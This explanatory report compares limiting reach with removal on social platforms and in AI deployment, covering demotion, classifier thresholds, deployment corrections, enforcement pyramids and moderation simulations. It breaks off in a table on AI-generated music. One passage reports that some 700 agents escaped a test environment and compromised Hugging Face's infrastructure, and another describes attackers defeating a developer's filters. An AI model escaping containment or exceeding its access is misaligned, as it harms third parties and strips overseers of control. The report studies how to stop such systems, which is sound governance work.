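# Limiting Reach Versus Removal in the Governance of AI Systems and Their Outputs

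## What is the difference between limiting reach and removing?

Removal takes content, an account or an artificial intelligence (AI) system out of use entirely, while limiting reach leaves it available but reduces how many people it gets to. Suppose a user of X, formerly Twitter, posts an insult aimed at a religious group. Under X's public help page *Our range of enforcement options*, the company can hide the post behind a notice and bar the author from posting again until the author deletes it or wins an appeal. It can instead leave the post up but drop it from search results, trends and the timelines that its software assembles for other users. Anyone who opens the author's profile can still read the post, but few people will come across it by chance.

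Developers of AI systems face the same choice, but their partial measures can reduce capability or autonomy as well as distribution. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how YouTube reduced distribution in 2019, when it began to recommend fewer videos promoting phony miracle cures or a flat earth but left them on the site. Anthropic, an American AI developer, reduced capability when it released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Software in front of the model diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). A capability limit is a restriction on what a deployed model will do for some users or requests. A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

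OpenAI's Operator, a program that carried out tasks on websites, had an autonomy limit, which restricts what an AI agent may do without a person's approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

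A company can arrange such steps into a graduated response, a set of increasingly severe measures with rules for moving up and down, and removal as the last step. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer three days after its release because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it and the company could not sort its users by nationality.

### Feeds, classifiers and thresholds

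People see most posts on a large platform in a ranked feed, which software orders for each user by what it estimates they will want to see. Demotion lowers an item's place in a feed, search results or recommendations. To find items to demote or delete, platforms rely heavily on classifiers, automated systems that score content or requests for a property such as likely harm.

A company acts on a score only when it exceeds a threshold the company has chosen, and different measures can have different thresholds. In its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, TikTok says that its software removes a video automatically only when it has high confidence in a violation, and passes other suspected violations to human moderators. On Gillespie's reading of the evidence, Facebook seems to use one classifier both to remove posts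 with high scores and to demote those that score slightly lower.

A platform might use a classifier that scores posts from 0 to 1, deleting everything above 0.95 and demoting everything between 0.80 and 0.95. A joke that scores 0.85 is a false positive, because it is harmless but the classifier flags it as harmful. A real threat that scores 0.60 is a false negative, because it is harmful but the classifier lets it through. Lowering the demotion threshold to 0.55 would catch the threat, but also every harmless post that scores between 0.55 and 0.80. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both. A mistaken demotion usually harms the author less than a mistaken deletion because the post still exists, which gives the platform some reason to set a lower threshold for demotion than for deletion.

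### How reduction became a recognised form of moderation

Platforms demoted posts for years before most people counted the practice as content moderation. Facebook mentioned it in passing as early as 2015, in an announcement about hoaxes. *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, by Facebook executives Rosen and Lyons (2019), describes the company's strategy since 2016, which is to remove content that violates its policies, reduce the spread of problematic content that does not, and give people additional information so they can choose what to read or share. Facebook set out the "reduce" part publicly in May 2018, and YouTube followed in January 2019. By then, both had faced about two years of criticism for recommending misinformation as well as hosting it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still describes the same three-part approach in *Taking action*.

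Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research and Cornell University, argued that limiting reach is a form of moderation and proposed calling it "reduction". The platform keeps hosting the content but limits how it circulates. It can refuse to recommend an item, recommend it less by ranking it lower, or withhold it only from some users, for instance by age or region.

The choice of word mattered because the alternatives carried assumptions. In a second essay, *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, Gillespie (2022) objects that the companies' own phrase, "borderline content", treats complicated behaviour as if it lay along a single line from acceptable to unacceptable. Critics preferred "shadowbanning", which had a narrow meaning on early bulletin boards: a moderator made a user invisible to everyone else while the site appeared to that user to work normally. Today's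 measures are mostly milder, so a platform can deny shadowbanning in the old sense while admitting elsewhere that it demotes posts. The term now commonly refers to any reach limit that a platform imposes without telling the person affected.

Platforms can also limit the reach of far more content than they remove. In July 2021 Facebook said it had removed over 18 million instances of COVID-19 misinformation since the start of the pandemic, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million other pieces of content about the disease. These are the company's own figures, published in reply to President Biden's accusation that it was "killing people", but they suggest that anyone who looks only at removals would miss about nine-tenths of the COVID-19 content it acted on.

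It is less obvious why a platform would keep content it considers bad enough to hide. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued in 2018 that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what the rules allow, wherever that limit lies, so a stricter rule would only move the problem. Gillespie doubts that people's tastes work this way and offers reasons less flattering to platforms. Demotion mostly avoids the accusations of censorship that deletion draws, lets a platform keep earning money from users who seek the content out, and lets it act against material it has trouble defining in a written rule. Some of this account comes from background conversations with a dozen or more platform employees, which outsiders cannot check, but the desire to avoid accusations of censorship at least fits the public quarrels of those years.

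Lawmakers and companies have since adopted the broader view. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, lists demotion and demonetisation beside removal and account suspension in its definition of content moderation. In April 2023 Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* presented limits on visibility as a way to move beyond the binary "leave up versus take down" approach. The company admitted it had not been open about limiting posts' visibility and promised to put visible labels on affected posts. It first labelled posts for hateful conduct and later extended the labels to abuse and harassment, civic integrity and violent content, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*.

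### Five kinds of deployment correction

Applying these ideas to AI requires distinguishing a few terms, for which Bengio and colleagues provide a glossary. An AI model is a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. An AI agent can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall it.

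Who can enforce a limit depends on whether the limit is in the model itself or in the system around it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the public version, was the same model with different classifiers around it. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the parameters and can run them without any such classifiers.

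For models that stay on the developer's own servers, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the range of measures between doing nothing and shutting down. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A deployment correction, in their usage, is a restriction that a developer imposes on a model in response to dangerous behaviour, use or outcomes after release. They distinguish five kinds:

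- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, function calls, users or applications.
- Capability or feature restrictions include filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), stopping customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task) and limiting its autonomy.
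- Use-case restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing, or replace a general model with narrower ones.
- Shutdown runs from pulling the model off the market to cutting its power or destroying it, and can include a ban on re-release until an independent review approves it.

Platform measures line up with these only loosely:

| Platform measure | Closest correction for an AI model | What stays available |
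|---|---|---|
| Label a post with a warning or context | None of the five | Everything |
| Demote a post | Frequency limit, such as a cap on prompts per hour | The whole post or model, to fewer people or at a slower rate |
| Exclude a post from recommendations, as TikTok does with its For You feed | Use-case restriction, such as no high-stakes applications | The post or model, outside the barred setting |
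| Suspend some account functions, such as posting or direct messages | Capability or feature restriction, such as no fine-tuning | The account or model, with fewer functions |
| Suspend or ban an account | User restriction, such as a blocklist | The platform or model, for everyone else |
| Delete a post | Shutdown | Nothing |

The order from mild to severe is only approximate. A blocklist completely cuts off the people on it but doesn't affect most customers, while a cap on prompts slightly inconveniences everyone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe a toolbox of measures that developers can combine. A developer might let only outside auditors fine-tune a model, or limit its autonomy only in high-stakes applications. Software can trigger a correction automatically when failures unfold fast, and people can trigger one when the case needs deliberation or the monitoring has missed something.

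Two hypothetical scenarios in the same work show how a developer might choose. In one, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and someone uses agents that outside programmers built on the model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the original cap for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters faster than its staff can repair them. That company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but concludes that attackers could break into those accounts. With no safe way to limit access, it withdraws the model from everyone.

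Most shutdowns so far have come early in a product's life. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had many users who depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer once other businesses have built on a model, since a shutdown can break those businesses' applications, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

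### Where the comparison between posts and AI systems breaks

Platforms and AI developers who host their own models both control public access and rely on classifiers that produce false positives and false negatives. Both can also usually reverse a partial measure more easily than a permanent removal.

Every reader of a post sees the same words, so a platform can judge them once. Much of the harm grows with the number of readers, so cutting the audience cuts the harm, at least roughly. A model produces a new output for each request, so its developer has no finished item to judge and must assess requests and answers as they come. The size of the audience also matters less where one answer to one person could do the damage. O'Brien and colleagues account for this difference by suggesting output filters against dangerous biological or chemical designs, and frequency limits against misinformation,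 where the danger lies in speed and volume. Frequency limits are the closest measure to demotion in their list, but a cap of a hundred answers an hour would do little to prevent harm if the first answer contained a workable pathogen design. Bans also affect different people, since a platform bans the author of a post and a developer bans the person asking the model for answers.

Perez points out that an agent with access to code, file systems and browsers can take actions that a chatbot would only describe, such as selling off a portfolio or erasing a file system. Limiting who hears about such an action afterwards does not undo it. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which withdraw its permissions or tools. Either may fall short, because the work can be spread over several models, cloud services and companies, and stopping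 it at one point may leave it running at another. In July 2026 some 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later.

Perez also looked for this difference in a larger record, using two language models from different laboratories to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for informational harms such as deepfakes was mostly legal or institutional. Somebody had a practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. The proportions are approximate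 because the coding relies on the models' judgement of what could have happened.

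## In theory, when is a partial limit better than removal?

A partial limit is better than removal when an item does more good than harm among its first readers but more harm than good among later ones, or when limited use has another advantage, such as producing information about the item. If harm and benefit both rise in proportion to reach, a partial limit is never strictly better than both removal and full reach. A small model of a single item shows why.

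### A model of one item

Suppose a post is harmful with probability p. At full reach it costs H if it is harmful and is worth V if it is harmless. The platform chooses r, the share of its normal reach that the post keeps, from 0 (removal) to 1 (no limit). If harm and value both grow in proportion to r, the expected net value is:

r[(1 − p)V − pH]

The part in brackets does not depend on r. If it is positive, each extra reader adds value on average and the best r is 1. If it is negative, each extra reader does damage on average and the best r is 0. It is zero when p = V/(V + H), and then every r is equally good. For example, if p = 0.3, V = 1 and H = 3, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the platform should remove the post. Halving its reach would halve the expected loss to 0.1, but removal would reduce it to zero.

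Now suppose that harm grows with the square of reach, so that half the audience means a quarter of the harm. The net value becomes r(1 − p)V − r²pH. It rises at first, because a few readers cause very little harm, and later falls. It peaks where one more reader would add as much expected harm as expected value:

r = (1 − p)V / (2pH), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

With the same numbers, r is 0.7/1.8, or about 39 percent of normal reach. The net value at that reach is about 0.14, compared with 0 for removal and −0.2 for leaving the post alone. The table keeps V = 1 and H = 3 and varies the chance of harm.

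| Chance that the post is harmful | Best reach if harm is proportional to reach | Best reach if harm grows with its square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 67% |
| 30% | 0% | 39% |
| 50% | 0% | 17% |
| 90% | 0% | 2% |

Squared harm makes the platform stricter with the 20 percent post and more lenient with the 30 percent one. Harm can also rise fastest at low reach, as with a pathogen design that a single reader could use to do most of the damage. If harm grew with the square root of reach, keeping 39 percent of the audience would give a net value of −0.29, which is worse than doing nothing.

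The case for demotion therefore depends partly on how harm grows with exposure. In *Remove or Reduce*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, Jeff Howard, a political philosopher at University College London, says that an occasional video promoting intermittent fasting probably does little harm, but a constant stream of them might. He thinks the same of racially insensitive jokes, and admits that these are conjectures social scientists would have to test. *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values* (Macdonald and Vaughan, 2023) recounts a British coroner's findings on the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, which are consistent with the idea. After she began viewing material about self-harm and suicide, platforms' algorithms selected more of it for her, and the coroner found that this material contributed to her death.

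These examples concern how often one person sees a kind of content, not how many people see a single post. To get the benefit of squared harm, a platform would have to demote the whole category, so that each user sees less of it. Halving the audience of one fasting video barely reduces exposure for someone whose feed contains fifty others.

### Learning, reversing and telling users apart

Even if harm is proportional to reach, a partial limit can help the platform learn more about an item. If V and H in the example are daily amounts, showing the post to a tenth of its audience for one day causes an average net loss of 0.02. If readers' reports during that day reveal whether the post is harmful, the platform can restore it when it is harmless, which is worth 0.7 on average for every later day. This justifies a partial limit only if the information comes from people using the item. If a moderator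 can tell whether the post is harmful by reading it, it is better to take the post down during the review.

The choice also depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If a platform wrongly deletes a post about an election and restores it after polling day, the post has still lost the audience it would have had before the vote. Suppose a mistaken removal causes a lasting loss of C. In the example, removal then has an expected loss of 0.7C, while limiting the post to 5 percent of its reach has an expected loss of 0.01. If the limit avoids the lasting loss, it is better whenever C exceeds about 0.014. The harm from a post can also be irreversible, and then the same reasoning favours removing it first and restoring it later if the removal was a mistake.

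Users also differ in how much they need access. Suppose a tenth of the readers are researchers and journalists who account for half of the post's value but only a tenth of its harm. Showing the post only to them yields a net value of 0.35 − 0.09 = 0.26, while showing it to everyone yields −0.2. Demotion is a crude way to select such readers, since it leaves the post available to anyone who looks for it. It works badly when the people most determined to find something are also the most dangerous or the most vulnerable, such as someone with an eating disorder who searches for extreme diets.

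### Penalties that rise in steps

Penalties also influence what people do next. In a 1970 essay, reprinted as Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist George Stigler explained why minor offences should carry minor penalties. An offender who faces a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected loss of $100. A larger fine deters more and costs the state little extra. But Stigler argued that offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit, so imposing the maximum penalty for everything would give them no reason to choose a lesser one. If a thief will lose a hand for taking $5, the penalty does not deter him from taking $5,000 instead.

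Marginal deterrence is the extra deterrent a person faces in moving from a smaller offence to a larger one. To preserve it, expected penalties have to rise with the gains from offending. If a platform bans people for insults and threats alike, someone who has decided to risk an insult faces no extra penalty for making a threat instead. Even with the same ban for both, the platform can raise the expected penalty for threats by looking harder for them. False positives weaken deterrence, because people who may be punished anyway have less reason to obey. Stigler compared sentencing to statistical sampling. A first offence may be almost an accident, and a longer record gives a better estimate of how likely someone is to offend again.

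This argument assumes people know the penalties and weigh them up, so it does not apply to shadow bans. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she reported that some users, though not all, follow rules that go against their short-term self-interest as long as they believe most others follow them too. They also monitor one another and punish violators, even at a loss to themselves.

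In 1990, Ostrom drew design principles from long-lasting arrangements of this kind. One principle is graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, according to the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*. A light first penalty suits people who cooperate as long as others do, because it shows everyone that violations get noticed without driving out a member who made a mistake.

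The same table lists conditions that large platforms mostly fail to meet: the group has clear boundaries, most of the people affected can help change the rules, and the monitors are users or answer to them. On a large platform, almost anyone can open an account, the company writes the rules, and the moderators answer to the company. Ostrom also warned against treating the principles as blueprints, and a feature that durable institutions share may not be what made them last.

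*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed an enforcement pyramid for government agencies that regulate businesses. The agency begins with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. It escalates only when the firm fails to comply, so most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid.

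Their main argument is that an agency can credibly threaten intermediate penalties. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would not accept such a response to an ordinary violation. Broadcasters know this, so an extremely strict law can produce very little enforcement. Intermediate penalties also remove the advantage of stalling, since a firm that delays compliance hoping to negotiate a better deal faces a higher penalty in the meantime.

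Ayres and Braithwaite expected the approach to work if the regulator meets cooperation with leniency and defiance with punishment (tit for tat), has a range of sanctions, and can impose one severe enough that firms would rather settle for a milder one. On this view, partial limits depend on removal as a credible last step. The book's empirical support is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

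Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, review the main criticisms of the enforcement pyramid. Where a risk is potentially catastrophic, the regulator may have to start near the top. Moving back down is difficult because punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. Gradual escalation also wastes resources on firms that respond more to competitors or industry culture than to the regulator. Baldwin and Black add that the pyramid offers little help with detection. In English sea fishing, for instance, inspectors could check only a small proportion of boats and landings, and nobody could determine how many violations they missed.

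John Braithwaite's current account is less mechanical than the pyramid diagram suggests. In *Responsive regulation*, he still presumes that regulators should try lower steps first, but he considers listening to those involved more fundamental than the pyramid. He also wants third parties to take part, because otherwise businesses' money will corrupt the regulator.

### A simulation of mixed measures

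A fixed ladder matches each penalty to the offence, but it doesn't account for the combined effect of thousands of such decisions on a platform. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated that problem using control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and other devices that repeatedly measure a system and adjust it. The simulated platform had 10,000 users, and each experiment consisted of ten runs of 100 time steps. For each post, a moderator could do nothing, warn the author, demote the post, remove it or ban the author.

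The researchers based the effects of each measure on earlier studies of real platforms:

- A warning leaves the post in place but makes the author's later posts 10 percent less harmful on average.
- Demotion cuts the post's contribution to harm, activity and engagement by 75 percent and does not change the author's behaviour.
- Removal eliminates the post's contribution and reduces both the harmfulness of the author's later posts and the author's activity by 20 percent.
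- A ban removes the post and ends the author's activity for good.

The targets were an average harmfulness of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same levels of activity and engagement as without moderation. The score, or loss, is the sum of the squared percentage deviations from these targets, so lower is better. In a second scenario, an outside event temporarily made users more likely to post harmful content.

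| Moderator | Rule | Loss in ordinary conditions | Loss in the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never acts | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Fixed removal | Removes posts that score above 0.7 | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Adaptive removal | Moves the removal threshold as overall harm changes | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Fixed ladder | Chooses the measure by the severity of the post | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | Forecasts the effects of each measure | 0.080 | 0.908 |
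| PID controller | Reacts to current, accumulated and changing deviations | 0.061 | 0.649 |

In ordinary conditions, fixed removal did worse than no moderation because the harm from reduced activity and engagement outweighed the gain in safety. The ladder had about half the loss of fixed removal, and the two controllers did far better still, using mostly milder measures. The predictive controller never banned anyone, and the PID controller used bans only briefly at the start.

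The surge nearly eliminated the ladder's advantage over removal. More posts fell into the ladder's most severe category, so it banned more users, who could not return when the surge ended. The controllers mainly removed posts, which kept their authors on the platform. In an emergency, then, it was better to remove more posts but avoid permanent bans.

These results depend on the researchers' choices. They gave harm, activity and engagement equal weight, and squaring the deviations penalises one large failure more than several small ones, which favours mixed measures much as squared harm does in the model of one post. They also assumed that effects are permanent and add up, so repeated warnings keep improving behaviour. Users in the simulation do not influence one another, and the controllers are given the average effect of each measure in advance. Tessa and colleagues outline a version that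 would learn these effects, sometimes choosing a measure partly for the information it would provide, but they did not test it. The simulation does not test whether reach limits change behaviour on real platforms.

### Necessity and proportionality

Human-rights law offers a different argument for partial limits, because anyone who restricts speech has to justify the restriction. Howard and Beatriz Kira apply its tests to platforms in a paper that Howard explained on UCL Uncovering Politics. A restriction needs a legitimate aim, some prospect of achieving it, and clear rules announced in advance. It also has to be necessary, so a platform should not remove a post if a milder measure would do. Finally, the benefits of the restriction have to justify the harm it does.

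Howard's example is a post denying that humans cause climate change. If the aim is to protect rational public debate, the platform only has to stop such falsehoods from dominating the discussion, which demotion can do without removal. Removal may also be disproportionate for a minor wrong, such as a single insensitive joke, because on most platforms it adds a strike to the author's account and can lead to suspension.

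This reasoning can favour demotion where the model of one post favours removal. In the proportional example, full reach causes an expected harm of 0.9. If the platform's legitimate aim is to reduce that to 0.2, cutting reach to 22 percent of its full level is enough and removal goes too far. The result depends heavily on how the platform describes its aim, since a platform that aims to eliminate the harm can always call removal necessary.

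Howard argues that demotion needs justification, against those who say that a right to speak is not a right to an audience. A law forcing platforms to demote everything that promotes Catholicism, for example, would plainly restrict free expression even though it deleted nothing. Howard accepts that companies have less dangerous powers than states, so a rule against misinformation might be proportionate for a platform but not for a government. Macdonald and Vaughan use the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, to show that posts can reach far fewer people without being removed. The protests began after a police officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager. They dominated discussion on Twitter, which did not yet filter its feed by algorithm, while Facebook's ranked feed was full of the ice bucket challenge, a popular charity stunt.

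Emily McTernan, the host of UCL Uncovering Politics, put a harder objection to Howard. She argued that weak demotion leaves harmful material where vulnerable people can find it, while strong demotion is close to a ban, like a state that lets an author publish a book but locks the few copies in a bunker. Howard conceded that demotion is a matter of degree and can be almost as severe as removal. So a platform that leaves a post with 2 percent of its reach cannot defend itself just by pointing out that the post is still online. *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (Dvoskin, 2023) criticises the whole human-rights approach, arguing that it gives power to experts while appearing to empower the public.

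The requirement of clear rules is especially hard to meet for "borderline" content. YouTube and Meta define it mainly as content that comes close to breaking their rules but does not. Macdonald and Vaughan observe that this definition reveals little about what makes content borderline. The category ranges from suggestive photographs to misleading claims about vaccines. Eight official British reports from 2018 to 2020 listed close to 100 online harms. The British government later dropped a proposed duty concerning "legal but harmful" content for adults, partly because such content was difficult to define. Rogers (2025) adds in *The need for greater transparency* that the boundary differs between platforms and shifts with political events, so the same post can be borderline on one site and forbidden on another.

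Vagueness is also a problem for the decision model, because nobody can estimate the chance that a post is harmful without specifying the harm. Macdonald and Vaughan propose replacing the general category with a complete list of defined content types. Platforms could add to the list only under independent oversight and after consulting the people affected. That would give users fair warning, but platforms would be slower to act against new kinds of harmful content.

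## How do platforms cut the reach of posts and AI-generated content?

Platforms cut reach mainly by lowering a post in users' feeds, keeping it out of recommendations or search results, or making it harder to share. The platform chooses the penalty, but the number of readers lost depends on which other posts compete for their attention. The model of one post instead assumed that a platform could directly choose any share of normal reach, such as 39 percent.

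### From a classifier score to a place in the feed

Demotion combines the classifier's score with a ranking score, which the platform calculates separately for each user, mostly by predicting whether that user will watch, like or share the post. In simplified form, the platform does this each time someone opens the app:

1. It collects the posts it could show this person.
2. It gives each one a ranking score.
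3. If a post's classifier score exceeds the demotion threshold, it multiplies the ranking score by a penalty, such as 0.5.
4. It sorts the posts by their final scores and shows them from the top.

Suppose a platform halves a post's ranking score from 0.9 to 0.45. In a feed with another post at 0.5, the demoted post falls behind it. If nothing else in a reader's feed scores above 0.45, the post stays first and the demotion changes nothing for that reader. The table shows the same post in three readers' feeds.

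| Reader | Scores of competing posts | Place with no penalty (0.9) | Place at half the score (0.45) | Place at a fifth of the score (0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| Chloe | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1st | 4th | 4th |

If the three readers each look at only two posts, all three see the post when its score isn't penalized. The post loses one reader if its score is halved, and all three if its score is cut by 80 percent. A platform that wanted to keep 39 percent of a post's audience would have to find the right penalty by experiment, and that penalty would change with the supply of competing posts.

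Demotion is least effective for people whose feeds would consist almost entirely of the demoted material. If every post a platform could show someone is an extreme diet video, halving the videos' ranking scores leaves their order unchanged. To reduce that person's exposure, the platform has to bring in other material or stop recommending the diet videos.

When a post spreads through sharing, a modest demotion can greatly reduce its total audience. Suppose 1,000 followers see a post and each viewer brings in 0.8 further viewers on average. The total audience is 1,000/(1 − 0.8), or 5,000. If demotion prevents a quarter of those onward views, each viewer brings in only 0.6 more, and the total falls by half to 2,500, even though all the original followers still see the post.

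The effect of ranking on reach can also depend on the platform's design. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulated users on networks modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. It estimated how switching from newest-first order to a ranking called "hot" changed the odds that a message would enter a user's queue. The regression results, converted to percentages, show no change in those odds on the Reddit-like network and drops of 46 percent on the Facebook-like one, 56 percent on the Twitter-like one and 99 percent on the TikTok-like one. The simulation tested ranking in general rather than penalties for particular posts, but it gives a reason to doubt that a penalty measured on one platform would have the same effect on another.

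### Other routes to a post

People also find posts through search, a friend's repost or a direct link, and different measures block different routes. Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, counts delisting, like demotion, as a newer way to manage visibility. Delisting removes a post from a list, such as recommendations or search results, instead of moving it down.

| Measure | What the platform does | How people can still find the post |
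|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Ranks the post lower | Scrolling further, or any other route |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Stops suggesting the post | Search, the author's profile, links and often followers' feeds |
| Search suppression | Leaves the post out of search results | Feeds, the author's profile and links |
| Sharing limit | Blocks or caps reposts and forwarding | Every route except the blocked forms of sharing |
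| Warning label | Adds a notice beside or over the post | Every route, sometimes with an extra click |

Exclusion has a more predictable effect than demotion because it doesn't depend on which other posts are competing for readers. Mistaken exclusions also do more harm, because a harmless post just above the threshold loses all its recommendations, while a demoted one may keep most of its readers. A label without a ranking penalty reduces reach only if it leads readers to ignore the post or not share it.

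The best public record of how often platforms use these measures is the European Commission's database under the Digital Services Act. Platforms must give a statement of reasons for each restriction, and the Commission collects the statements there, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) explains. The form for these statements has four kinds of restriction, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024): on visibility, on payments, on the provision of the service and on the account. It also has a field for the end date of a visibility restriction.

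*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the entries from social media platforms and found that 79.3 percent were visibility restrictions, 17.6 percent were account restrictions and 3.1 percent were restrictions on the service. For Facebook and Instagram, however, more than half of the entries were account restrictions.

Article 17 of the Act counts the removal of a post as a restriction on its visibility, so deletions and demotions fall under the same heading and only the sub-type separates them. The entries therefore don't show that platforms limit reach four times as often as they remove content. Platforms also write the entries themselves. None of the entries recorded a monetary restriction, although withholding advertising revenue was already a common penalty on YouTube. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) describes an earlier study that found inconsistencies and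 failures to comply in ten days of entries.

Platforms' separate reports to the EU give some counts of reach limits alone. The American Mind, a conservative magazine that regards these limits as censorship, found 123,217 items with restricted reach in one of X's reports, nearly 55 percent of the total discussed in its article. X left the aggregate figures out of its later reports. The article also cites Facebook's August 2025 report, in which demotion was almost the only response to alleged misinformation.

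### How much exposure do these limits prevent?

A count of demoted posts does not show how many views the platform prevented. Rogers notes in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that researchers have relied largely on users' experiences and platforms' own reports because reductions in visibility are hard to reconstruct from outside.

YouTube published the best-known company figure in December 2019. It said that after more than 30 changes to its recommendations that year, Americans spent 70 percent less time on average watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure leaves out viewing through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites. Outsiders also could not check which videos YouTube had counted as borderline. If YouTube used the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the result, any borderline videos the classifier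 missed would be neither demoted nor counted.

Facebook said it reduced the distribution of accounts that repeatedly shared false stories. Théro and Vincent (2022), in *Investigating Facebook's interventions against accounts that repeatedly share misinformation*, measured the effect from outside the company. They used fact-checkers' ratings to find such accounts and tracked their engagement (reactions, comments and shares). After a page had shared two or more false stories, its engagement per post fell by a median of 43 percent in one dataset and 62 percent in another. Among pages that said Facebook had notified them of the penalty, the median fall was 25 percent between the 30 days before the notice and the 30 days after it.

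The pattern was different for Facebook groups, whose engagement per post halved around June 2020. They had roughly doubled their posts since early 2019, so total engagement with the repeat offenders was back at its early 2019 level. A penalty on each post doesn't limit an account's total reach if the account can post more. The study measured engagement, which only approximates views. Facebook also did not assign the penalty at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall in engagement.

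Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, fitted a model inspired by the spread of disease to 10.5 million tweets about false claims during the 2020 US election. They used it to simulate measures such as removing posts, slowing their spread and encouraging people to think before sharing. Most measures were unlikely to achieve much alone at realistic strengths, but a combination substantially reduced the simulated spread.

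The earlier sharing example shows how modest measures can add up. If one measure cuts onward views by 10 percent, the total audience falls from 5,000 to about 3,570. Three such measures, each cutting the remaining onward views by 10 percent, reduce it to about 2,400. This assumes the measures work independently. If a warning label and a prompt to reconsider deter the same cautious people, adding the second achieves less.

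Studies of this kind have to estimate exposure, since outsiders can see a retweet but not a view. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates the number of tweets each user sees in a period as:

tweets seen = a × (retweets in the previous period) + b

Here b is a baseline for every user and a is the number of extra tweets seen for each earlier retweet. The researchers choose both values to fit the data. If b were 100 and a were 20, the formula would give 200 tweets this month for someone who retweeted five times last month, but only 100 for someone who reads for hours without retweeting. Any estimate of how much exposure an intervention prevents depends on this assumed link between retweeting and exposure, which is least plausible for people who read but don't retweet.

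Outside audits can also find suppression where there is none. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) compared the reach of videos on opposing sides of American and Middle Eastern politics. When it pooled hourly snapshots, the gap between the two sides on Israel and Palestine appeared highly significant (p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷). But repeated snapshots of one video are not independent observations, and neither are videos from the same account. When the audit compared accounts instead, it found no statistically significant gap in reach. Comparing accounts leaves fewer observations and could miss a small effect, but the estimated differences were also close to zero.

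Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but usually only the platform can run them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 200,000 users. The published counts of posts restricted on X don't show how many views each post lost.

### AI-generated music

AI-generated material is harder to handle because a platform has to classify where each item came from instead of what it says or shows, and has to do so for an enormous number of items. Music offers the clearest comparison because streaming services have responded very differently to the same kind of material. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, surveyed several of their policies in late November 2026. The table shows the services' policies in early December.

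| Service | Treatment of AI-generated music | Basis for identifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Allowed, with a tag | Disclosure |
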